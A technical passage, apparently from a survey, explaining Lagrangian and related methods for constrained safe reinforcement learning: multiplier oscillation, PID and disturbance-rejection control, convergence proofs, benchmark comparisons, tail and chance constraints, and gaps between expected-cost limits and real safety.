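The two step sizes are hard to choose in practice. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it break the constraint. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists slow progress and sensitivity to the ratio of the two step sizes as known weaknesses of the method.

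### Circling in the two-action example

In the two-action problem, the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ. If the policy climbs its gradient while λ descends, both at the same speed and in continuous time, then

dp/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = p − 0.3

The saddle point is p = 0.3, λ = 1. The squared distance from it, (p − 0.3)² + (λ − 1)², changes at the rate

2(p − 0.3)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(p − 0.3) = 0

The distance to the saddle point never changes, so the pair circles it forever. From p = 0.5 and λ = 1, for example, p swings between 0.1 and 0.5 and λ between 0.8 and 1.2. While p is above 0.3, λ keeps rising. λ peaks when p falls to 0.3, and p keeps falling until it reaches 0.1, when λ is back to 1. The multiplier therefore runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag in their training curves for a simulated four-legged robot.

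When p and λ take simultaneous steps of finite size η, their squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, or 1% when η = 0.1. From the same starting point, one circuit takes about 63 steps, and p hits zero at step 92. After that, p swings between 0 and roughly 0.65, while λ swings between roughly 0.68 and 1.38. The average cost over a cycle is still 0.3, but the final policy depends on when training stops.

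The list above describes simultaneous steps, in which the policy update uses the old λ and the λ update uses the old policy's cost. Stooke and colleagues instead update λ first and use the new value to update the policy. In the example, this order stops the oscillations from growing. The path stays within a few percent of a circle, but it gets no closer to the saddle point on average.

Updating the policy faster doesn't stop the oscillation either. If p moves ten times as fast as λ, the circle becomes an ellipse, and p swings about three times as widely as λ. In the extreme case, p jumps between 0 and 1 whenever λ crosses 1, which is the switching between best responses described earlier.

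The cause is a lack of friction. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues consider the general problem of minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and λ grows at rate αg(x), the two first-order equations combine into one:

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Dots stand for rates of change over training time. The equation is that of a mass on a spring, where the last term pulls x back towards the constraint and the matrix A acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that x settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that the friction opposes motion in every direction. But A contains only curvature terms, and in the two-action example return and cost are both linear in p, so A is zero.

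The same holds for any CMDP expressed in terms of its occupancy measure ρ, since return and cost are both linear in ρ. When the policy is a neural network, return and cost are not linear in its parameters. The resulting curvature can have either sign, so it may damp or amplify the oscillations.

### Controlling the multiplier

Because the ordinary update adds up the excess cost over time, control engineers would call it integral control, and they know that such rules tend to overshoot. Their usual remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Stooke and colleagues apply to the multiplier:

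λ = max(0, K_P(Ĉ − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_prev))

Here I is the running sum of Ĉ − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero, and Ĉ_prev is the previous round's cost. The proportional term responds to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to a rise in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves only integral control. The integral term is necessary because without it λ would drop to zero as soon as the cost reached the limit.

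The proportional term adds the missing friction. In continuous time it adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, where β is its strength, and the resulting force never acts in the direction of motion. In the two-action example, λ becomes I + β(p − 0.3). The squared distance from the saddle point, measured with I in place of λ, falls at the rate 2β(p − 0.3)². With steps of 0.1 and β = 1, the squared distance shrinks by 9% per step on average instead of growing by 1%. Any small β above 0.1 turns the spiral inwards.

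A derivative term alone would slow the cycle in this example without shrinking it. In curved problems it can act before a violation occurs, but Stooke and colleagues caution that it may also cause instability.

They tested the controllers on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals and incur costs when they touch hazards. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. In one Doggo task, the cost limit was 50 per 1,000-step episode. Under integral control, the cost oscillated unless K_I was large, but a large K_I also reduced the return, apparently because λ swung between extremes from one round to the next and interrupted reward learning. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in another Doggo task.

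Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, proportional-integral control lowered the total violation during training for every robot and for most values of K_I. The controller gains still depend on the scale of the rewards, because λ* does. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. With this adjustment, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 produced nearly identical learning curves.

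A quadratic penalty on the excess cost has a similar effect, and in the two-action example it adds exactly the same friction as the proportional term. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version by Dai and colleagues that penalises the excess only when the cost is above the limit, so it adds friction during only part of each cycle. The approach seems to work poorly in methods that use a network to produce a separate multiplier for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which such a penalty did little to stabilise the multiplier network and often reduced performance.

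### Rejecting disturbances

PID control has three gains to set, and *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a competing method, counts the extra tuning against it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce that burden with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They model the cost as a moving object and the multiplier as a force that slows it. Everything else that affects the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, counts as a single unknown disturbance. (The model as printed has λ speeding the cost up, but the update rule makes sense only with the opposite sign.)

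The method adds two things. The first is a moving limit r(t), which starts at the current cost and slides smoothly down to d, so that λ doesn't jump at the beginning of training. With a speed setting of 0.1 and a cost that is initially steady, half the gap remains after about 17 units of training time. The other is an observer, a running estimate of the disturbance based on how the cost has been moving. Its gain ω determines how quickly the estimate adapts. The algorithm adds this estimate to λ to cancel the disturbance. Substituting the observer into the control rule gives

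λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(C − r) + (k_d + ω)(Ċ − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(C − r)dt − r̈

where C is the cost and k_p and k_d are gains. Zhang and colleagues present PID as a special case of this formula. But the formula is itself a PID rule, applied to the gap between the cost and the moving limit, with a correction for the limit's acceleration. The real additions are the moving limit and a procedure for choosing ω.

An ablation is consistent with this reading. With PPO on the RacecarGoal task, the cost exceeded the limit during 33% of training under the full method, 54% without ω, 65% without the moving limit, and 79% under ordinary PID control.

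Their main theorem assumes bounds on how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost and its rate of change, and on the size and speed of its remaining fluctuations. If ω exceeds a threshold computed from those bounds, the observer has a smaller error than integral control at every frequency. The theorem doesn't compare the observer with PID control. It also applies only to the model, in which λ sets the acceleration of the cost. The model is an approximation even in the two-action example, where λ sets the speed of p. The bounds aren't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from differences between noisy cost measurements.

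The experiments cover PPO and three other reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | CarPush: integral | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: integral | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
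| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest violation rate in every row, but with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal its difference from PID is smaller than the spread between runs. The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. All three figures match one setting in a sensitivity test, PPO on RacecarGoal with k_p = 0.01, where the violation rate was 20% for ADRC and 79% for PID. With k_p = 1, ADRC's rate was 70%, so its performance still depends heavily on the choice of gains.

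### Methods whose last policy converges

Neither controller comes with a proof that the policy converges to the constrained optimum. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves such convergence for two other methods. Its guarantees apply to the last policy, while earlier ones, including the one for the gradient method in the previous section, applied to averages over training. Both methods update the policy and λ at the same time with the same step size.

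One method adds curvature to the Lagrangian by rewarding the policy's entropy (its randomness) and adding a quadratic penalty on λ, both weighted by a parameter τ. The modified problem has a unique saddle point, and the curvature damps the oscillation, but the new saddle point differs from the original one. In the two-action example without discounting, the multiplier now obeys dλ/dt = p − 0.3 − τλ, so it stops changing only when p = 0.3 + τλ, which is above the limit of 0.3. The solution is p ≈ 0.38 with τ = 0.08 and p ≈ 0.31 with τ = 0.01.

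Getting close to the true optimum therefore requires a small τ, which also weakens the friction. If Slater's condition holds and the current policy's values are known exactly, the theorem guarantees that a measure of distance from the modified saddle point shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per step, down to a floor that grows with η/τ. To bring both the loss of return and the constraint violation below ε, Ding and colleagues set η proportional to ε⁴ and τ proportional to ε². The number of steps then grows as (1/ε⁶)log²(1/ε), so halving the permitted error takes more than 64 times as many steps.

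The result extends to large problems in which the policy depends on a limited set of features, but the squared errors in the estimated values must then be of order ε⁸. This requirement is severe because for ε = 0.1 it means squared errors of 10⁻⁸, up to a constant.

Their other method keeps the original Lagrangian. In each round, the algorithm takes a trial step using the previous gradient, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then takes the real step from where it started. Optimisation researchers call this an optimistic gradient method. On a circular path, the gradient at the trial point points slightly more towards the centre. In the two-action example with steps of 0.1, the squared distance from the saddle point eventually shrinks by about 1% per step, almost exactly the rate at which it grew before. The distance falls from 0.2 to 0.01 in roughly 590 steps.

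The theorem for the optimistic method guarantees geometric convergence to a true saddle point but needs more assumptions. Besides Slater's condition, all optimal policies must visit the states in the same proportions, and every state must have a nonzero probability of being the initial state. The step size can be at most (1−γ)³ divided by four times the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and the rate of convergence depends on the square of the step size. So although the last policy converges geometrically under these assumptions, the guaranteed rate may be extremely slow in a real problem.

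In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for all methods, which the theorem allows only if γ is below about 0.07. The older gradient method oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. The optimistic method reached the highest return with almost no oscillation, and the regularised method settled at a slightly lower return. PID control also avoided oscillation, but its return was far from optimal.

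With either method, the designer can also tighten the limit by a suitable small margin during training, so that the last policies eventually satisfy the original limit exactly but earn a slightly lower return.

### Results on benchmarks

The main early rival of the Lagrangian approach was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At every update, CPO looks for a nearby policy that improves the return and approximately meets the limit, rather than slowly adapting a multiplier. This requires a projection and a time-consuming line search. Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared the two approaches in 2019 when they introduced Safety Gym. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in that comparison.

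Later comparisons broadly agree. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, ranks Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO-type methods second. The CPO-type methods kept returns close to those of unconstrained learning but sacrificed safety, especially on complicated robots. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms. In a car navigation task from *Saute RL* (2022), CPO and a Lagrangian method had almost the same average cost during training (16.75 and 16.65), compared with 19.88 without a constraint.

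*Saute RL* also casts doubt on the advantage of PID control, because its experiments showed no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier update, even after considerable tuning. In the car task, PID had a lower average cost, 13.72, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary update. On another task, Reacher, none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged.

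Spoor and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the multiplier itself, with 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a related suite. They first trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each, and plotted return against cost. They then chose two cost limits per task and compared the best fixed λ with the ordinary update and with proportional-integral (PI) control. Some of the results, averaged over the last 5% of training, are:

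| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary update: return | Ordinary update: cost | PI control: return | PI control: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| PointPush | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3,128 | 22.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 2,940 | 315 | 3,366 | 387 |

No method is best in every case, and the best method for a task can change with the limit. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update kept average cost within the limit 12 times, while PI control and the fixed λ each did so nine times, though several of the misses were small. The comparison is somewhat unfair to controllers because it used the same gains, with no derivative term, for every task.

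The results with fixed multipliers illustrate the problem of ties at λ*. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across ten runs. On Ant with the same limit, it was 506, with a standard deviation of 296. A multiplier that was right on average still produced very different policies in individual runs. Ordinary variation between training runs may also contribute to these differences.

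Their curves also show how far deep reinforcement learning can be from the theory. In theory, the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so its slope can't increase as the limit loosens. But on the Hopper task, the measured curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again. Either training missed better policies at intermediate values of λ, or averaging and smoothing over very different runs distorted the curve.

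### Updating the multiplier at deployment

The multiplier can also keep adapting after training stops. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy that must handle an unfamiliar task without changing its weights. The policy is a Transformer, a network that processes sequences. It learns from recorded histories in which a teacher searches for a hidden goal or speed limit and then exploits what it has found. On a new task, its input is the growing record of its own experience and the remaining cost budget.

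This basic method, Safe Algorithm Distillation, responds to overspending only in ways it learned during training. Kwon and colleagues add an explicit correction called A-Lag. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a))

where π is the trained policy. The multiplier starts at zero, and after each episode the ordinary update adjusts it to that episode's cost, within fixed bounds. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also update λ during operation, but their policy has to learn a response to every λ in advance. A-Lag trains only at λ = 0 and calculates the adjusted probabilities afterwards.

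The policy changes gradually as λ rises, with no tie or sudden switch between actions, because the exponential formula weighs predicted cost against departure from the trained policy. If the trained policy in the two-action example picked fast half the time, the adjusted policy would pick it with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.38 at λ = 0.5 and 0.3 at λ ≈ 0.85. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost falls with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost under the adjusted policy. Raising λ has no effect if every action has the same predicted cost.

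They tested A-Lag on five environments: a grid world, two navigation tasks and two running robots with hidden speed limits. Average cost per episode was lower than with Safe Algorithm Distillation alone in all five, but average final return was also lower in four. The correction can't ensure that the agent stays within budget, because ĉ covers only the next step and the first episode runs with no correction. An action that is harmless now but leads to damage later therefore carries no penalty.

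## What a limit on expected cost guarantees

Suppose that training has succeeded and the final policy is feasible. It then satisfies

(1−γ) E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

The left side combines three averages. The expectation averages over runs, the discounted sum averages over time steps, and the starting distribution μ averages over the states in which a run can begin. Low costs in some runs, time steps or starting states can therefore offset high costs in others.

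Suppose a robot has a limit of 25 on its expected total cost per episode. It starts in an empty corridor nine times out of ten and in a crowded workshop otherwise. A policy with a cost of 0 from the corridor and 250 from the workshop is feasible, although its cost is ten times the limit whenever it starts in the workshop. If costs are discounted, damage late in an episode also hardly affects the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a unit at the start.

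### Equal averages, unequal risks

Averaging cost over episodes can hide rare disasters. Suppose two policies each have an expected cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The first has a cost of 25 in every episode. The second has a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%, where it does damage at every step. Both satisfy a limit of 25. If they also earn the same return, the Lagrangian has the same value for both at every λ, so the method does not favor the first policy.

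A limit on the mean does say something about bad episodes. If costs are never negative and a fraction p of episodes cost at least a, those episodes alone contribute at least pa to the mean. This gives Markov's inequality for the total cost C of an episode:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

With a mean of 25, at most 25% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. The rare-disaster policy reaches the second bound exactly, so the mean alone can't give a tighter one. Real policies are often well below these bounds. In the car task from *Saute RL*, the mean cost under PID control allowed up to about 17% of episodes to cost 83 or more, but only about 1% did.

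### From expected cost to the probability of harm

Often the designer cares about whether the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Let c be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and let B be a limit on the unnormalised discounted cost. If u_t is the probability that the state at step t is unsafe, the limit says that

Σ_t γ^t u_t ≤ B

To bound the risk up to some step T, first drop the later steps, which can only make the sum smaller. Each remaining weight γ^t is at least γ^T, so γ^T times the sum of u_0 to u_T is also at most B. Finally, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

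P(any unsafe state by step T) ≤ B / γ^T

With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, γ^T is about 0.366, so keeping the risk below 5% requires B to be about 0.018, or 0.00018 per step in normalised units. The required B falls to 0.00033 for T = 500 and to about two millionths for T = 1,000.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this result for time spent in the safe set. They define a safe policy as one that stays in the set for all time with high probability, but the discounted limit guarantees this only up to step T. They also show that the tightened limit is achievable if some policy has at most a γ^T(1−γ)δ chance of ever leaving the safe set, where δ is the permitted risk. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the threshold is 0.018%, so meeting the condition for a 5% risk over 100 steps requires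 that a far safer policy exist.

For episodes of fixed length without discounting, the factor γ^T disappears, and an expected number of unsafe steps of at most δ is enough to keep the probability of harm at or below δ. If the cost counts unsafe steps, a limit of 25 per episode, which is common in benchmarks, gives no bound on that probability, because every episode could contain 25 unsafe steps.

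The bound can also be much too cautious. Suppose every run that enters the unsafe set does so at step 50 and stays there for 100 steps. Each such run has a discounted cost of about 38. A limit of 0.018 on the expected cost then allows only about 0.05% of runs to enter the unsafe set, a hundredth of the intended 5%.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens if a designer uses the undiscounted rule but trains with a discount. The designer allows an average of δ/(T+1) unsafe steps per step, weighted by γ^t. The true risk can then exceed δ by a factor of up to

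(1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1−γ)γ^T)

This factor is about 1.7 for γ = 0.99 and T = 100, so a nominal 5% limit could allow 8.6%. For an episode of 500 steps, the factor is about 30 and the limit guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by this factor restores the guarantee but makes the limit stricter.

Ending each episode at the first violation, as *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does, can make expected cost equal the probability of harm. Each episode then costs either 0 or 1, so without discounting the mean cost is the probability of a violation. But ending the episode also ends the rewards. In the navigation task of Paternain and colleagues, the reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal, so a crash that ended the episode would spare the agent further negative rewards. The constraint would still limit the number of crashes, but the agent would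 have a reason to crash as often as the limit allowed.

No choice of limit can keep a noisy system safe forever if every step carries some risk. With a 0.1% risk per step, the chance of staying safe is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero for such systems, and proposes comparing policies by how fast the probability of having stayed safe falls over time. In the long run, this probability is multiplied by a constant factor at each step, and a factor closer to 1 means a safer policy. Under certain conditions, the factor is the same for every starting state.

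### Limits on the worst episodes

A designer who worries about rare disasters can constrain the tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, study constraints on two measures of the tail. The value at risk at level α is the smallest z such that an episode costs at most z with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 1−α share of episodes, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95.

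The table adds a third policy with a mean of 25, which costs 100 in a quarter of its episodes.

| | Steady | Frequent | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | always 25 | 100 in 25% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes, otherwise 0 |
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of a cost of 100 or more | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Value at risk, α = 0.95 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 25 | 100 | 500 |

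The rare-disaster policy looks the safest of the three under value at risk, because its disasters fall outside the 95% of episodes that the measure covers. A rule that at most 5% of episodes may have a cost of 100 or more would accept this policy and reject the frequent one, while a CVaR limit of 100 would do the opposite. Value at risk suits a problem with one well-defined failure, such as a collision, while CVaR also accounts for how bad the failures are.

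If the CVaR of the cost at level α is at most β, then at most a fraction 1−α of episodes cost more than β, and the mean cost is also at most β. When costs are nonnegative, a limit on expected cost also implies a limit on CVaR, but a loose one. For example, if the mean cost is 25, the worst 5% of episodes can average up to 25/0.05 = 500.

The Lagrangian method still applies, because CVaR has a convenient formula:

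CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1−α) ]

The objective here is a cost to minimise. The algorithm treats ν as an extra variable and adjusts it together with the policy to lower the Lagrangian, while adjusting λ to raise it. At the optimum, ν equals the value at risk.

But the current state no longer contains all the information the policy needs. With ν = 100 and α = 0.95, an episode that has accumulated a cost of 20 can incur another 80 without penalty. Once the total reaches 100, each further unit adds 20 to the constraint. Chow and colleagues therefore include the accumulated cost in the state for their actor-critic algorithms, which makes the learning problem larger. Episodes with a total cost below ν also contribute nothing to the constraint's policy gradient, so with α = 0.95 only about one episode in 20 affects it. The convergence proofs guarantee only a locally optimal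 policy.

### Limits on the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits the probability of leaving the safe set directly, instead of relying on the bound B/γ^T. It requires the agent to stay in the safe set through step T with probability at least 1−δ. This guarantee applies to whole trajectories, but it doesn't distinguish a brief violation from a long one.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) calculates how much more return the chance constraint can allow than a tightened limit on expected cost. For undiscounted episodes, let P_E be the best return when the expected share of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T+1), and let P_C be the best return under the chance constraint. Every policy that meets the expected-cost limit also meets the chance constraint, so P_C is at least P_E.

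For the other direction, take a policy that meets the chance constraint. It is unsafe at some point in at most a share δ of episodes, so its expected share of unsafe steps is at most δ. It is therefore feasible if one loosens the expected limit from δ/(T+1) to δ. The multiplier λ* of the tighter problem caps the gain in return from this change, and

P_E ≤ P_C ≤ P_E + λ* δT/(T+1)

The difference grows with how much safety reduces performance on the objective. A smaller δ may not shrink the difference, because λ* depends on δ. The result assumes that the learner can represent every policy.

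A similar argument gives the same upper bound, λ*δT/(T+1), on the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem. The earlier proof of a zero gap doesn't apply because it relies on the occupancy measure, which gives the expected time the agent spends in unsafe states but not how that time is spread across runs, so two policies with the same expected unsafe time can have very different chances of staying safe.

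The other difficulty is computing the gradient, because standard policy-gradient formulas work for sums of costs, and a probability over a whole trajectory isn't such a sum. Chen and colleagues derive an explicit formula for this gradient and a version with lower variance. Mestres and colleagues use a more general identity, in which one scores each complete episode, for instance 1 if it stayed safe and 0 otherwise, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy, since it assigns credit to hundreds of actions based on a single bit.

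The evidence on whether the direct approach is better is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that it balanced return and safety better in their experiments. On humanoid and drone tasks, Mestres and colleagues found that a direct chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was sparse. They went back to a cumulative cost and smoothed it so that the penalty grows as the agent approaches the edge of the safe set. The theorem compares the best policies under each constraint and doesn't establish which one gradient training is more likely to find.

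### A limit for every state

The strictest approach constrains every state the agent visits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step and from every possible starting state. Since h is positive in unsafe states, a policy that satisfies this constraint never enters one. The analysis assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the current state and action determine the next state. If noise could push the agent into any state, there might be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

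One way to check the condition is to add up c over the future, with c = 1 in unsafe states as before. The discounted sum F(s) is zero exactly when a run from s never becomes unsafe, so the requirement is F(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state. The computational cost is that a continuous problem has infinitely many starting states, and each needs its own multiplier λ(s). A neural network therefore takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier. After each policy update, the method computes the target

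max(0, λ(s) + βF(s))

where β is the weight of a quadratic penalty, and trains the network to predict it. Under standard assumptions, the multipliers converge and every limit of the policies is feasible and optimal.

If F is the sum of unsafe steps, it can never be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly and Slater's condition fails. The network's target can then rise but never fall, so if the network once penalised a state too heavily, the penalty stays too high unless fitting errors lower it. Reachability functions, which measure how close a run comes to danger, avoid this problem because they can be negative when the whole run is safe.

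A multiplier for each state can also show which states are risky. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, train such multipliers for highway driving. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint doesn't bind in that state, and a finite positive value means that the car is at the constraint's boundary. If no policy can satisfy the constraint from that state, the multiplier grows without limit, so they treat any value above a fixed threshold as infinite.

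A small navigation experiment by Paternain and colleagues shows why using the same multiplier for every danger can be a poor choice. An agent had to avoid five obstacles, each with its own limit and multiplier. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for an obstacle that was easy to go around, to 2.835, for one near the goal. When they used the lowest value for all five, the agent fell short of the required safety. With the highest value, the agent was safe but earned less reward.

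### Violations during training

The guarantees above apply to a policy that satisfies its constraint. Policies the learner tries during training may not, because λ may be too low at the time to make them safe. For example, with a multiplier that starts at zero, the two-action learner goes fast for 15 rounds, at an expected cost more than three times the limit. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, consider such violations a major drawback of the Lagrangian method.

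In the navigation experiment, each obstacle had a required safety level of 99.9%, and training took 40,000 iterations of one simulated run each. Average safety reached the required level for all five obstacles only after about 10,000 iterations, though the final policy was safer than required. The early crashes do no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real building would have physically crashed.

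The alternative that Chow and colleagues propose starts from a safe policy and keeps a budget L(s) for every state. The budget must cover the immediate cost and the discounted expected budget of the next state:

L(s) ≥ c(s) + γ E[L(s′)]

Substituting this inequality into itself repeatedly shows that the total discounted cost from s is at most L(s). If the budget in the starting state is within the limit, every new policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, including those produced during training. This again requires one constraint per state. In large problems, the method approximates the constraints and corrects either the network's parameters or its actions, so each policy only nearly satisfies the limit.

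Mestres and colleagues modify the gradient step instead. At each update, they choose the direction closest to the one that improves the return, among those that keep the constrained cost from rising near its limit. On a squatting task for a simulated humanoid, this method had fewer violations than PPO with a Lagrangian and earned a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task.

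*Recovery RL* uses two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over when a learned critic predicts that the proposed action is too likely to cause a violation. The critic first learns from recorded examples of violations. In simulations, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many on a physical robot.

### Violations that cancel in the average

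Even a proof that constraint violations vanish over the course of training may permit frequent violations. Many such proofs bound the sum of C_k − d over K episodes, where C_k is the expected cost of the policy in episode k. Overcautious policies make negative contributions to this sum and cancel the violations of others. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this weak regret. They contrast it with strong regret, which counts only the excesses:

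weak: Σ_k (C_k − d)  strong: Σ_k max(0, C_k − d)

The two-action learner's ten-round cycle shows the difference between weak and strong regret. Three fast rounds exceed the limit by 0.7 each, and seven slow rounds stay below it by 0.3 each. The slow rounds offset the fast ones in weak regret, which is 3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0 over a cycle. Strong regret counts only the excesses, because driving slowly in one episode does not undo a crash in another. It grows by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 every cycle for as long as training lasts.

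Müller and colleagues say the cancellation arises because the standard algorithm oscillates. Their algorithm builds on the regularised method of Ding and colleagues and explores the environment while it learns. They prove that its strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average excess per episode therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by any fixed amount.

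This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, although methods based on linear programming already had similar guarantees. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length, and it assumes Slater's condition. It still allows violations early in training. Because C_k is an expected cost, low-cost runs of a policy can still offset its high-cost runs, even though strong regret prevents cancellation between policies. For example, the rare-disaster policy has zero strong regret under a limit of 25.

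### Estimation error

The algorithm estimates a policy's expected cost by averaging over a sample of episodes, which may miss rare disasters. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, each round covered only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. A sample of that size from the rare-disaster policy contains no disaster 60% of the time, so the measured cost is zero and the algorithm lowers λ. If the sample contains one disaster, the measured cost is 50, twice the true value. Estimating this policy's mean cost to within 5 units with 95% confidence would take about 3,700 episodes.

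Choosing among many saved versions of a policy makes the problem worse. A designer who keeps the best performer among those with a measured cost under the limit will tend to pick a version whose true cost is higher than measured.

Learned cost predictions introduce further errors. Jang and colleagues point out that safety critics often output scores that do not match the true probability of staying safe, which can lead to inconsistent or overcautious decisions. *Recovery RL* also protects the agent only if the critic is accurate and the recovery policy lowers the risk.

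Theory can account for these errors, but its requirements are hard to meet. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the violation throughout training is at most the sum of two terms. One accounts for the bias of the estimates, and the other shrinks as the number of episodes per update grows. If all estimates lie between −1 and 1, and a designer wants a sampling error of 0.01 over 1,000 updates with a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 226,000 episodes per update to estimate the constraint. Estimating the constraint's gradient for a network with 100,000 parameters requires about 46 billion episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this requirement and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. In those experiments, their policies were much safer than the theorem could guarantee.

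Testing the finished policy takes far less effort if the test only has to check whether harm occurs. If 59 independent test runs contain no violation, we can rule out a risk of 5% or more per run with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. The result holds only for the conditions tested. A policy that is safe in a simulator may not be safe on a real robot, which is why Mestres and colleagues randomise friction, disturbances and sensor errors during training.

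### Harms missing from the cost function

A limit on expected cost restricts only what the cost function measures. Suppose the two-action problem gains a third action, a shortcut, with reward 1 and recorded cost 0. The shortcut does as much damage as going fast, but the designer left this damage out of the cost. The learner will always take the shortcut. Its recorded cost is then 0 and its return rises from 0.3 to 1, but the actual damage per step also rises from 0.3 to 1.

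The training data would not reveal the error. Expected cost is below the limit, so λ* is zero, which normally indicates that the safety constraint does not worsen the objective. More data or a better algorithm would only make the learner more likely to choose the shortcut. The limit even encourages this choice, because it restricts only the damage that is recorded.

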